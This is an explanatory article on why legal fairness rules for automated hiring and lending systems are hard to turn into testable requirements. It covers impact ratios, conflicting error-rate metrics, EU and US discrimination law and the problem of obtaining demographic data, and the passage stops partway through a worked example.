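# Why Fixed Fairness Rules Are Hard to Implement in Deployed AI Systems

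## What a fairness rule asks of a running system

Fairness rules for artificial intelligence are legal or company requirements about how a computer system's decisions may affect different groups of people. Governments and companies have written them for software that ranks job applicants, flags welfare claims for investigation, sets loan terms or chooses who sees an advertisement. A typical rule specifies the groups to compare, a statistic to calculate and a document to publish or file. Many of these rules are hard to implement when someone has to make a working product follow them.

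New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the more concrete fairness rules. Since July 2023, it has barred employers in the city from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. This bias audit must report impact ratios, which compare how often the tool favours each group of applicants. An engineer who has to implement the requirement still needs to know which groups, decision, data, period and threshold to use.

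The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the groups by the sex and race or ethnicity categories of the EEO-1, a form on which private employers with 100 or more staff describe their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. There are two sexes, seven race or ethnicity categories and fourteen combinations of the two. Age and disability are not included. The decision can be any step at which the tool selects or scores candidates, including an early screen. The rule covers that step only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The data should be historical, meaning records of the tool's real use. An employer with too few records for a "statistically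 significant" audit may use test data, which the rule defines only as data that is not historical.

The rule is less clear about the period. The one-year limit runs from the date of the last audit, but the rule does not specify how long a period the audit's data must cover. In one official example, an employment agency has six months of records, and in another, an employer has three years. The rule also sets no passing threshold; the employer must publish the ratios, whatever they are. An engineer who wants a target number has to take it from elsewhere, usually federal employment law.

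### Rules, standards and two kinds of discrimination

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A *rule* has its content fixed in advance, so an inspector can check compliance without making a new judgement. The one-year limit on New York's audits is a rule. A *standard*, such as a duty of "reasonable care", gets its content case by case. (This differs from a technical standard, which is a specification published by an engineering body.) The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the main federal guidance on hiring tests, include a rule in the form of a numerical test for disparities between groups. They also include a standard, advising employers to set cut-off scores that are "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency". No program can check compliance with that standard until somebody decides what is reasonable for the job.

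The law behind the guidelines recognises two kinds of discrimination against protected groups, which are people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of that characteristic. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a client note from the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, gives the example of a job requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

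A disparity can start a disparate-impact case but does not decide it. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent. A model that never receives an applicant's sex or race can still have a disparate impact, so checking only its inputs would miss the problem.

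### The four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, and its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that the employer has to justify. The tool in the example is exactly at this threshold, and if it advanced 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would fall below it to 0.78.

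The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note, and the Uniform Guidelines include exceptions to it. A gap may count as adverse impact despite passing the four-fifths test if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", while one that fails the test may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

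How much this matters depends on the number of applicants. In the case where 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women advance, a tool that favoured neither sex would still produce a gap at least that wide about 12 times in 100, so an agency might well disregard the ratio of 0.78. If 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84, which is above 0.8, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide less than once in 1,000 times. An engineer can write the comparison with 0.8 in one line of code. The exceptions are harder to code because the guidelines set no threshold for a difference that is significant in "practical terms".

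The city's own worked example illustrates the small-numbers problem. Its lowest impact ratio, 0.789, is for Native American women, of whom the imaginary tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group this small out of the ratios, because the city allows this for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The federal basis of the four-fifths rule is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination," because employers who fear liability for unequal results may select by race to even them out, which is disparate treatment. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate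 Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce it. But in July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 form, and by October it had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

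New York's rule takes its groups from the form and describes its calculations as consistent with the guidelines. If both documents disappear, the city's formula will still work because the city wrote it out in full, but the rule's definition of the groups will refer to a form that employers no longer file. Drafters who fix a rule's content in advance often do so by citing documents they don't control.

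### Why a data rule is easier to check

Many of the same employers must also follow data-governance rules, such as requirements to delete applicant records after a set period, restrict who may open them, and log access. Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements* (2026) explains that private employers in the United States must generally keep personnel records for one year, and longer if the records bear on a discrimination charge. An engineer can check the one-year minimum with a database query that lists every record deleted too early, and can check access by comparing the accounts that can open the files with the people who should be able to. New York's rule contains similar duties, requiring the employer to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool and to keep the audit summary online for at least six months after last using it. A dated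 record is usually enough to check whether the employer met such duties, and to see what went wrong if it didn't.

An impact ratio is not in anybody's file. It is a property of a population, and it depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. If $r_g(t)$ is the share of group $g$ that scores at or above a cut-off $t$, the group's impact ratio is

$$\frac{r_g(t)}{\max_h r_h(t)}$$

where the maximum runs over all the groups in the comparison. Suppose that the 100 men and 100 women keep the same scores from the same model, and the employer lowers the cut-off so that 80 men and 72 women pass. The ratio for women rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the employer raises the cut-off instead, so that 20 men and 12 women pass, it drops to 0.6. Nobody has touched the model in either case.

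The impact ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the company advertises more widely and another 100 women apply, 25 of whom pass at the original cut-off. The tool now advances 65 women instead of 40, but their selection rate falls to 65/200, or 0.325, and their impact ratio falls to 0.65. Under the federal guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact where special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. New York's formula has no such adjustment, so the company would publish a worse ratio after reaching more women.

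Data rules also have engineering limits. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to fit a set of records, and deleting a record from the database afterwards doesn't change those numbers. A database query will show that the record is gone, but the model will still reflect it. To be sure of removing its influence, the engineer has to retrain the model without it, which can be expensive. US regulators have sometimes acted on the model itself. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which several federal agencies issued under the previous administration, records that the Federal Trade Commission had required firms to destroy algorithms trained on data that they should not have collected.

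Restrictions on access can miss their purpose in a similar way. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank with two AI components. One checks customers' identity and the risk of money laundering. It may lawfully use nationality and place of birth, and it outputs a risk score. The other receives that score and decides how much credit a new customer gets. An access log would correctly show that the credit model never opened the nationality field, but the risk score can still act as a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it.

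### The parts of a deployed system

The bank's problem lies in the connection between its two components, so inspecting either one alone could miss it. An inspection should cover the whole *deployed system*, which is a model together with the data, thresholds, software and people that turn its output into decisions about people. In hiring, applicants submit material such as a CV or a recorded interview. Software converts this into a form the model can process, and the model produces a score. A threshold or a ranking turns scores into a shortlist. A recruiter reads the shortlist, perhaps along with other information, and decides whom to interview, and someone is eventually hired.

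These parts often belong to different organisations. The *provider* builds the tool. The *deployer*, here the employer, uses it, and commonly chooses the cut-off and employs the recruiter. Even a provider that tests its model carefully may not know how strictly a given customer will screen with it. According to the 2024 joint statement, one source of discrimination in automated systems is that developers do not always understand the contexts in which others will use their products.

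The result of a fairness test can depend on which part of the hiring process is measured. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, the "bottom line", and usually take no action over individual components if the whole shows no adverse impact. New York's audit covers the tool. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and interviewers then hire ten of each, the tool's ratio is 0.8 and the ratio for the whole process is 1. If the tool instead advances 50 of each, and interviewers hire 20 men and 10 women, the tool's ratio is 1 even though women are hired at half the rate of men.

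Both measurements also include only people who applied. The federal guidelines exclude recruitment from the selection procedures they cover, so neither figure would reflect the effect of an advertisement that few women saw. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that audits of automated tools in isolation are incomplete because human decision-makers and other connected tools also affect who gets hired.

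### Four ways a rule can fail

A fairness rule can fail at four points between its text and its effect, and each needs a separate remedy. Clearer drafting won't help a team that has no data on its applicants' race, and more data won't help if the rule uses a badly chosen statistic.

Some fairness rules are too vague to translate into a test. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. An engineer cannot tell from this requirement whether to compare approval rates or error rates. "Financial background" might also cover income, employment history or place of residence, and a lender can hardly ignore all of those.

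In other cases the team has a test but lacks the data to run it. Impact ratios require each applicant's sex and race, which the employer may not have. The city's worked example counts 2,571 people and leaves out 250 whose sex or race is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data was among the main weaknesses of the real audits. In the European Union, data protection law restricts collecting much of the information that a test for discrimination would use.

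A system can also pass the test without having the intended effect. For tools that score candidates, New York's audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The employer could then interview only the ten highest scorers, all of them men, and the audit would not show this.

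Finally, a good result may not last. An audit describes the applicants, cut-off and model version that produced its data. A month later, the employer may tighten the cut-off, the provider may update the model, or a new advertisement may bring in different applicants. New York's one-year limit depends only on the date of the audit, so the published ratios can stay legally valid for months after they no longer describe the tool.

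## Turning a legal duty into a testable requirement

Software engineers list what a system must do as requirements, and they try to give each one a pass-or-fail test. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes fairness requirements as conditions under which software makes equitable decisions and avoids discriminatory outcomes. To test such a condition, a team has to choose the protected groups, the decision, the population in which to compare the groups, the fairness metric (the statistic to compare) and the tolerance (the largest gap the team will accept).

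Ramadan and colleagues criticise the vague requirement to treat loan applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. That requirement leaves all five open. They propose that a good requirement should specify the people it protects, their protected characteristics, any attributes that the system may justifiably use even if a protected group loses out, and the notion of fairness. Their example of a justified attribute is eyesight, because an authority may refuse blind applicants a driving test. The list is useful, but a team that completed it would still have to pick the decision and the tolerance.

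### Groups, decision and population

"Financial background" is an odd choice of characteristic for a legal duty, because the EU's equality directives do not protect people on the basis of income or socio-economic background (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*). For goods and services, the directives cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. A bank that compared its rich and poor applicants would be testing for something the directives allow, and would miss the groups they protect. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does mention "property" and "social origin", but lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds private companies.

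The bank also has to decide who belongs to each group. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, discuss a Danish case in which some foreign-born people were asked for extra identification when they wanted a car loan. The Court of Justice of the EU held that country of birth does not by itself show ethnic origin, so a bank that used birthplace to record ethnicity could run a careful test on groups that the court would not accept. The court has also refused to recognise discrimination from the combined effect of age and sexual orientation where neither characteristic was enough alone. New York's rule, by contrast, requires ratios for combinations of sex and race.

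Many lenders do more than approve or refuse a loan. Suppose a bank offers 100 men 40 cheap loans and 20 expensive ones, and offers 100 women 20 cheap loans and 40 expensive ones. It refuses 40 people of each sex. A test of approval against refusal finds no difference, although men are twice as likely to get the cheap loan. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that auditors should measure the decision in the form the organisation makes it. Even testing each category against all the others can hide differences in errors, because a customer who deserved a cheap loan would count the same whether they got an expensive one or were refused.

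The choice of population can change the result. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to another bank, which requires a minimum income. Of these applicants, 100 men and 50 women meet the requirement, and the bank approves 80 of those men and 40 of those women. The approval rates among all applicants are 40% for men and 20% for women, but among applicants who meet the income requirement, both rates are 80%.

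Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. Restricting the test to people with enough income makes sense if income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy for a protected characteristic can hide a disparity. Wachter and colleagues find the same choice of comparison group in hiring. If someone accused Amazon of using a biased hiring algorithm, the comparison could cover everyone the advertisement might reach, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. The Court of Justice has rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the provision at issue applied to all of Germany, but regional figures were acceptable in a case about a law that covered only Bavaria's civil servants.

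### Four fairness metrics

Suppose the bank uses a model to predict which applicants will default, and refuses everyone whom the model flags. Write $F=1$ if the model flags an applicant, $Y=1$ if that applicant would default, and $G=g$ if the applicant belongs to group $g$. Four common metrics are then:

$$\text{selection rate}_g = P(F=0 \mid G=g)$$

$$\text{FPR}_g = P(F=1 \mid Y=0,\ G=g)$$

$$\text{FNR}_g = P(F=0 \mid Y=1,\ G=g)$$

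$$\text{PPV}_g = P(Y=1 \mid F=1,\ G=g)$$

Each of these measures becomes a definition of fairness if the team requires it to be equal across groups. Equal selection rates mean that the bank approves the same share of each group. Equal false positive rates (FPR) mean that applicants who would repay are equally likely to be wrongly refused in every group. Equal false negative rates (FNR) mean that the model misses the same share of future defaulters in each group. Equal precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

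Which of these matters most depends on what a flag does to people. A false negative helps a loan applicant, who gets a loan that the model should have flagged. But if a school uses a model to choose pupils for extra tutoring, a false negative means that a pupil who needed help didn't get it. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions better than criminal justice. Doctors would not want equal diagnosis rates for an illness that is more common in one sex.

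Selection rates are also much easier to measure. The bank needs only its own decisions and each applicant's group. The other three metrics depend on $Y$, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this, or lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

### Why the metrics conflict

In most real populations, it is impossible to satisfy all of the metrics at once, so a team that can't decide between them can't solve the problem by requiring them all. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

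Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, meaning that a share $p$ of them would default. There are $pN$ future defaulters, and the model catches a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, so the number of correct flags is

$$TP = (1-\text{FNR})\,pN.$$

Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, so $\text{PPV} = TP/(TP+FP)$, where $FP$ is the number of wrong flags. Rearranging gives

$$FP = TP \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

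The false positive rate is $FP$ divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who would repay. Substituting the expressions above gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, every term on the right is equal except $p/(1-p)$. Their false positive rates must therefore differ whenever their base rates do, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

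Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
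| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

The bank can correctly report that its flags are equally reliable in both groups and that it misses the same share of defaulters in each. But applicants from group A who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused as their counterparts in group B. The selection rates also differ, with an impact ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

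The bank could equalise the false positive rates by making the model worse for group B. If it raised that group's false positive rate to 20% and kept the false negative rate at 20%, the model would wrongly flag 160 people in group B and correctly flag 160. Flags would then be correct 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B.

This is roughly what happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its high-risk scores were equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded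 reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With these rates, the identity shows that a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raised their false positive rate further.

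The base rate may also be unreliable, since data on reoffending usually records arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if the conduct doesn't. Equal error rates on that data would then be equal for predicting arrest, but not necessarily for predicting reoffending. The team therefore has to specify how it will measure $Y$ as well as which metric it will use.

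In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

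### How much a tolerance helps

Few organisations need their metrics to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility results matter much less in practice once a team accepts a small gap.

For example, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, the identity gives false positive rates of 20% and 13.3%. That gap is too large for a team with a tolerance of five percentage points. But if the PPV is 82% in the first group and 78% in the second, with the FNR unchanged, the false positive rates become 17.6% and 15.0%, and the gaps in all three metrics are within tolerance.

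Bell and colleagues found that, with a five-point margin, a solution often exists when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20. Solutions are easier to find when the base rates are near 50% and the model's precision is high. Tight limits on how many people the organisation can select also help, because a good model can fill a short list with its most confident predictions. Adding groups defined by combinations such as race and sex makes solutions harder to find, because the largest gap in base rates between these smaller groups is usually wider.

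They tested this on five real datasets, with 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. In 29 of them, at least one list size allowed all three metrics to match within a small margin. The size of the base-rate gap did not alone determine whether this was possible. In one of the three combinations where it was not, the task involved a Ukrainian-language exam, and the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students. A task on travel times in New York had a gap of more than 20 points between racial groups, but its base rates were closer to 50%, and all three metrics could match for lists of between 5% and 55% of the people.

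These results show that a suitable list exists, but not that a team could produce it. The solver in the experiment selected people using data that already included their true outcomes. A bank has to choose before it knows who will default, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable model. Very short lists can also make false negative rates look similar across groups because they leave out most people in need. If half of all pupils need tutoring and a school has places for 5% of them, even a perfect model will miss at least 90% of those in need. Rates near 90% in every group might satisfy the test even though few of the pupils who need tutoring would get it.

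Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a model can approximately satisfy their three conditions only when it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Bell and colleagues' results are consistent with that proof, and show that many real cases can count as "close" if the tolerance is a few percentage points.

It also matters whether the tolerance is set in percentage points or as a ratio. In the earlier example, the two groups had base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. If the bank improves its model until precision is 95% in both groups, with the same false negative rate of 20%, the false positive rates fall to 4.2% and 1.1%. The gap is now about three percentage points, so the model passes a five-point test. But one rate is still four times the other, and this would be true at any level of precision below 100%, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. A rule that sets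 its tolerance as a ratio, as the four-fifths rule does for selection rates, could therefore fail a very accurate model that a rule in percentage points would pass.

### A requirement that a program can check

Once all five choices are made, the loan requirement might read: "Each quarter, among people who apply for a personal loan and meet the published minimum income, the false positive rates for women and men must differ by no more than five percentage points." A programmer could turn this into a test if they could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. Someone would still have to justify the minimum income, the focus on false positives and the five-point limit.

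Ramadan and colleagues propose giving engineers a template with blanks for the groups, attributes and notion of fairness, supported by a machine-readable map of legal and technical concepts. Software would convert the completed template into checks that run whenever the code changes. In their example, a bank sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age in that population, the check would warn the engineers about this split before the bank used the system.

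The plan could catch mistakes early, but somebody would have to specify what the law permits. US credit law restricts the use of age, while the EU directives on goods and services don't cover it, so a warning about age might matter in Chicago but not in Copenhagen. The check also couldn't determine whether income is a justified reason to treat people differently. Magalhães and colleagues note that practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies, and that translating legal norms into technical constraints introduces the translator's own interpretation.

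Engineers may overlook that interpretation because of how their field discusses fairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) reviewed 45 software engineering articles and 25 from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 engineering articles defined fairness through the distribution of outcomes, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. The humanities and social science articles tied fairness to history, institutions and power. The reviewers had planned to record which metrics both sets of articles used, but dropped the question for the humanities because it didn't apply.

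### Whether a court would accept the number

Even if the bank passed the test, it would not know whether it had complied with EU equality law. That law prohibits direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment in US law but does not require intent, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Weerts and colleagues say that an engineer who asks which values of a metric are lawful will usually be told some version of "it depends".

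Wachter and colleagues reviewed cases from the Court of Justice and national courts and found that judges choose the groups, the comparison and the size of an unacceptable gap to fit the facts of each case. Judges mostly describe the gap in words such as "considerably more" or "far more". When they do give figures, these are usually the share of women among the people whom a practice disadvantages. The Court of Justice found 80% sufficient in one case, and 87% and 87.9% in others. An Advocate General, who advises the court, thought that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller gap may be enough if it has persisted for a long time.

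The 80% in that case measures something different from the four-fifths rule, though an engineer could easily confuse the two. In the example of the bank with an income requirement, women's approval rate was half of men's, so their impact ratio was 0.5, far below 0.8. Yet the bank refused 160 women and 120 men, so women made up only 57% of the people refused. The same decisions look like strong evidence of discrimination by the American measure but weak evidence by the Advocate General's.

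Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as intentional and valuable. A court can consider the kind of harm, the history of the group and the reasons for the practice, none of which appear in a table of error rates. The Court of Justice has also said that claimants may prove indirect discrimination without statistics. This helps people who have no access to a company's data, and it avoids what the Advocate General called a "battle of numbers", which favours the side with more convincing figures.

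But judgement alone works badly for algorithms, as Wachter and colleagues also argue. Anyone who reads a job advertisement saying immigrants need not apply can see that it discriminates. An applicant rejected by a model, however, sees only her own rejection and may have no reason to suspect discrimination. If courts have no agreed way to examine the overall pattern of decisions, companies can choose whichever metric makes them look best.

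They propose that courts start from a standard statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, among people who are similar in some legitimate respect. In the income example, women made up 57% of the people refused and 33% of the people accepted, which suggests a problem. Among applicants with enough income, women made up 33% of both groups. A judge who saw both results could focus on whether the income requirement was justified.

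This seems a sensible division of work, because both sides have the same evidence and the judge still decides what it means. However, the statistic is not neutral between ideas of fairness. It compares who was accepted and refused without accounting for who would have repaid, so it is closer to equal selection rates than to equal error rates. There is also no value of the statistic that guarantees a company is safe from a claim. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, says that a court may find discrimination in a system that a metric rates as fair, and may accept a disadvantage that has an objective justification. On this view, metrics are still useful for finding risks.

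A disparity can have legal consequences before a court reaches a verdict. Grazioso and colleagues explain that it may create a presumption of discrimination, and the organisation then has to prove that it did not break the law. A bank that has measured its disparities and recorded the reasons for its choices will find that easier to prove than one that only has a passing score.

### What the EU AI Act adds

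The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. To determine what is prohibited, an engineer has to return to the case law, where the answer depends on context. The duty also concerns data rather than the decisions that the four metrics describe.

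The Act's terms are little help in writing a test. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) notes that the Act does not define "bias" and that "fairness" is not a specific legal term. Meding borrows a definition from a 2021 Commission document, which describes bias as repeatable errors that create "unfair outcomes". That definition relies on an idea of fairness, so an engineer can't use it to work out how to measure fairness.

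The Act also does not specify a metric. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats this as a critical gap and proposes a framework of quantified criteria. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) raises the related questions of which biases lead to discriminatory models and how much evidence would show that a provider had tried hard enough to find and correct them.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) tries to turn the Act into technical checks. One check is that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, which leaves room to choose which ones. The lender in the worked example could satisfy it by reporting that precision was 80% in both groups and leaving out the false positive rates of 20% and 5%. Meding calls this kind of selective reporting "fairness hacking".

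A technical standard could prevent it by fixing one metric or requiring providers to report several. Meding expects the Act's provisions to benefit from the standards now in preparation. Fixing one metric would make compliance easier to check, but the impossibility results mean it would also commit every provider to one side of disputes like the one over COMPAS. Requiring several would expose the conflict between them and leave the provider to explain its choice. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a 2026 amendment makes the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and providers, standards bodies and courts still have to work out how to measure bias.

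## Getting the demographic data the test needs

All four metrics in the loan example compare groups, so the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. It often doesn't have this information. Privacy law or company policy may forbid recording applicants' ethnicity or health, and applicants may wonder why a lender wants to know their race before deciding on their loan.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that credit card and car loan companies in the United States had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could not require applicants to state their race. They could only invite applicants to volunteer it, on the understanding that it would be used to check compliance and would not affect the lending decision. Health insurers could ask new members about race and ethnicity but could not get the same information from existing members.

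### Leaving the characteristic out of the model

A company without this data may argue that its model can't discriminate by race because it never receives anyone's race. Researchers call this property *unawareness*, which means the model gives the same answer to any two applicants whose records differ only in the protected characteristic.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a bank that never uses race can still approve one group far more often than another. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The bank approves everyone with a high income, which means everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. Because income acts as a proxy for race, the bank approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.43. The bank can't calculate this ratio because it has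 no record of race and sees only 100 approvals and 100 refusals.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring group membership can also make everyone worse off when the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose a bank lends only where at least 60% of similar applicants repay. Among people with a short credit history, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay, and among people with a long one the figures are reversed. If the two groups are equally represented in each category, a bank that ignores group membership will see a 50% repayment rate for both kinds of history and lend to nobody. A bank that could consider group membership would lend to people in group A with short histories and people in group B with long ones. In a real case from insurance, the gap between what men and women paid eventually grew after insurers had to stop using sex to set premiums.

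Testing for racial disparities is separate from using race in lending decisions, which would usually be disparate treatment. US regulators have used estimates of borrowers' race to look for disparities while barring lenders from using the same estimates to decide on loans.

### Asking people directly or through someone else

The obvious way to learn people's race is to ask them, but the answers can mislead if some people don't reply. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the employer's tool selects 600 from group A and 450 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The employer then asks the applicants their race. All the selected applicants reply, but only half of the rejected ones do. Among those who reply, the selection rates are 600/800, or 75%, and 450/725, or 62%. The ratio is now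 0.83 and the tool passes, even though neither group was more reluctant to answer than the other.

Asking on the application form avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. But applicants who expect discrimination may be the most likely to leave the question blank, and then the employer can't tell how they fared as a group.

An employer could have an outside organisation collect the answers so that recruiters never see them, but someone then has to match two sets of records, and people who are hard to match drop out of the test. A company could also buy the data from a broker, but the data may be guesses about people who never agreed to this use. Cryptography could in principle let two organisations compare outcomes by group without revealing any individual's group, but Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure protocols for this were lacking.

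A team can also recruit a test panel of volunteers who state their race, sex or disability and then go through the system as if they were applicants. Consent is easier to get this way, but the volunteers may have different qualifications from real applicants, which would change the impact ratio. Panels also tend to be small. If the true selection rates are 60% and 45%, a panel with 100 people from each group will show a ratio of 0.8 or more about one time in three, by chance. With 1,000 people per group, that falls to about 7%.

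### Inferring race from a name and address

When nobody has asked people their race, US regulators and lenders often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census data on how common each surname is in each racial group with census data on where members of each group live.

Take an applicant with surname $s$ who lives in area $a$. The first step is to look up $P(r \mid s)$, the share of people with that surname who belong to racial group $r$. The next is to look up $P(a \mid r)$, the share of that group's national population who live in the applicant's area. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

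$$P(r \mid s,a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(a \mid r')}$$

Here is a made-up example with three groups:

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Members of the group who live in this area, per 100,000 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Product | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimated probability | 25% | 70% | 5% |

Based on surname alone, the applicant is more likely to be white than Black, but adding the address reverses this. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is not quite true. The census counts people of Vietnamese and Indian descent as Asian, but the two groups tend to have different surnames and may live in different places.

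An auditor who wants to calculate selection rates usually turns each probability into a label. With a threshold of 50%, the applicant above counts as Black. With a threshold of 80%, the applicant gets no label and is left out of the test. A high threshold can remove most of the data. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, which used only location, on about 17 million US mortgage applications. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

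The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, relied on BISG estimates in a case that cost the car loan company Ally $98 million. Republicans in Congress called the method junk science, and studies found that it tended to exaggerate disparities.

### How wrong labels can hide a disparity

It may seem odd that a method with many errors would exaggerate a disparity, because random errors do the opposite. In the hiring example, the two groups are the same size and their true selection rates are 60% and 45%. Suppose the auditor's method puts 20% of each group, chosen at random, into the other group. The people labelled as group A are then 80% group A and 20% group B, and the measured rates are:

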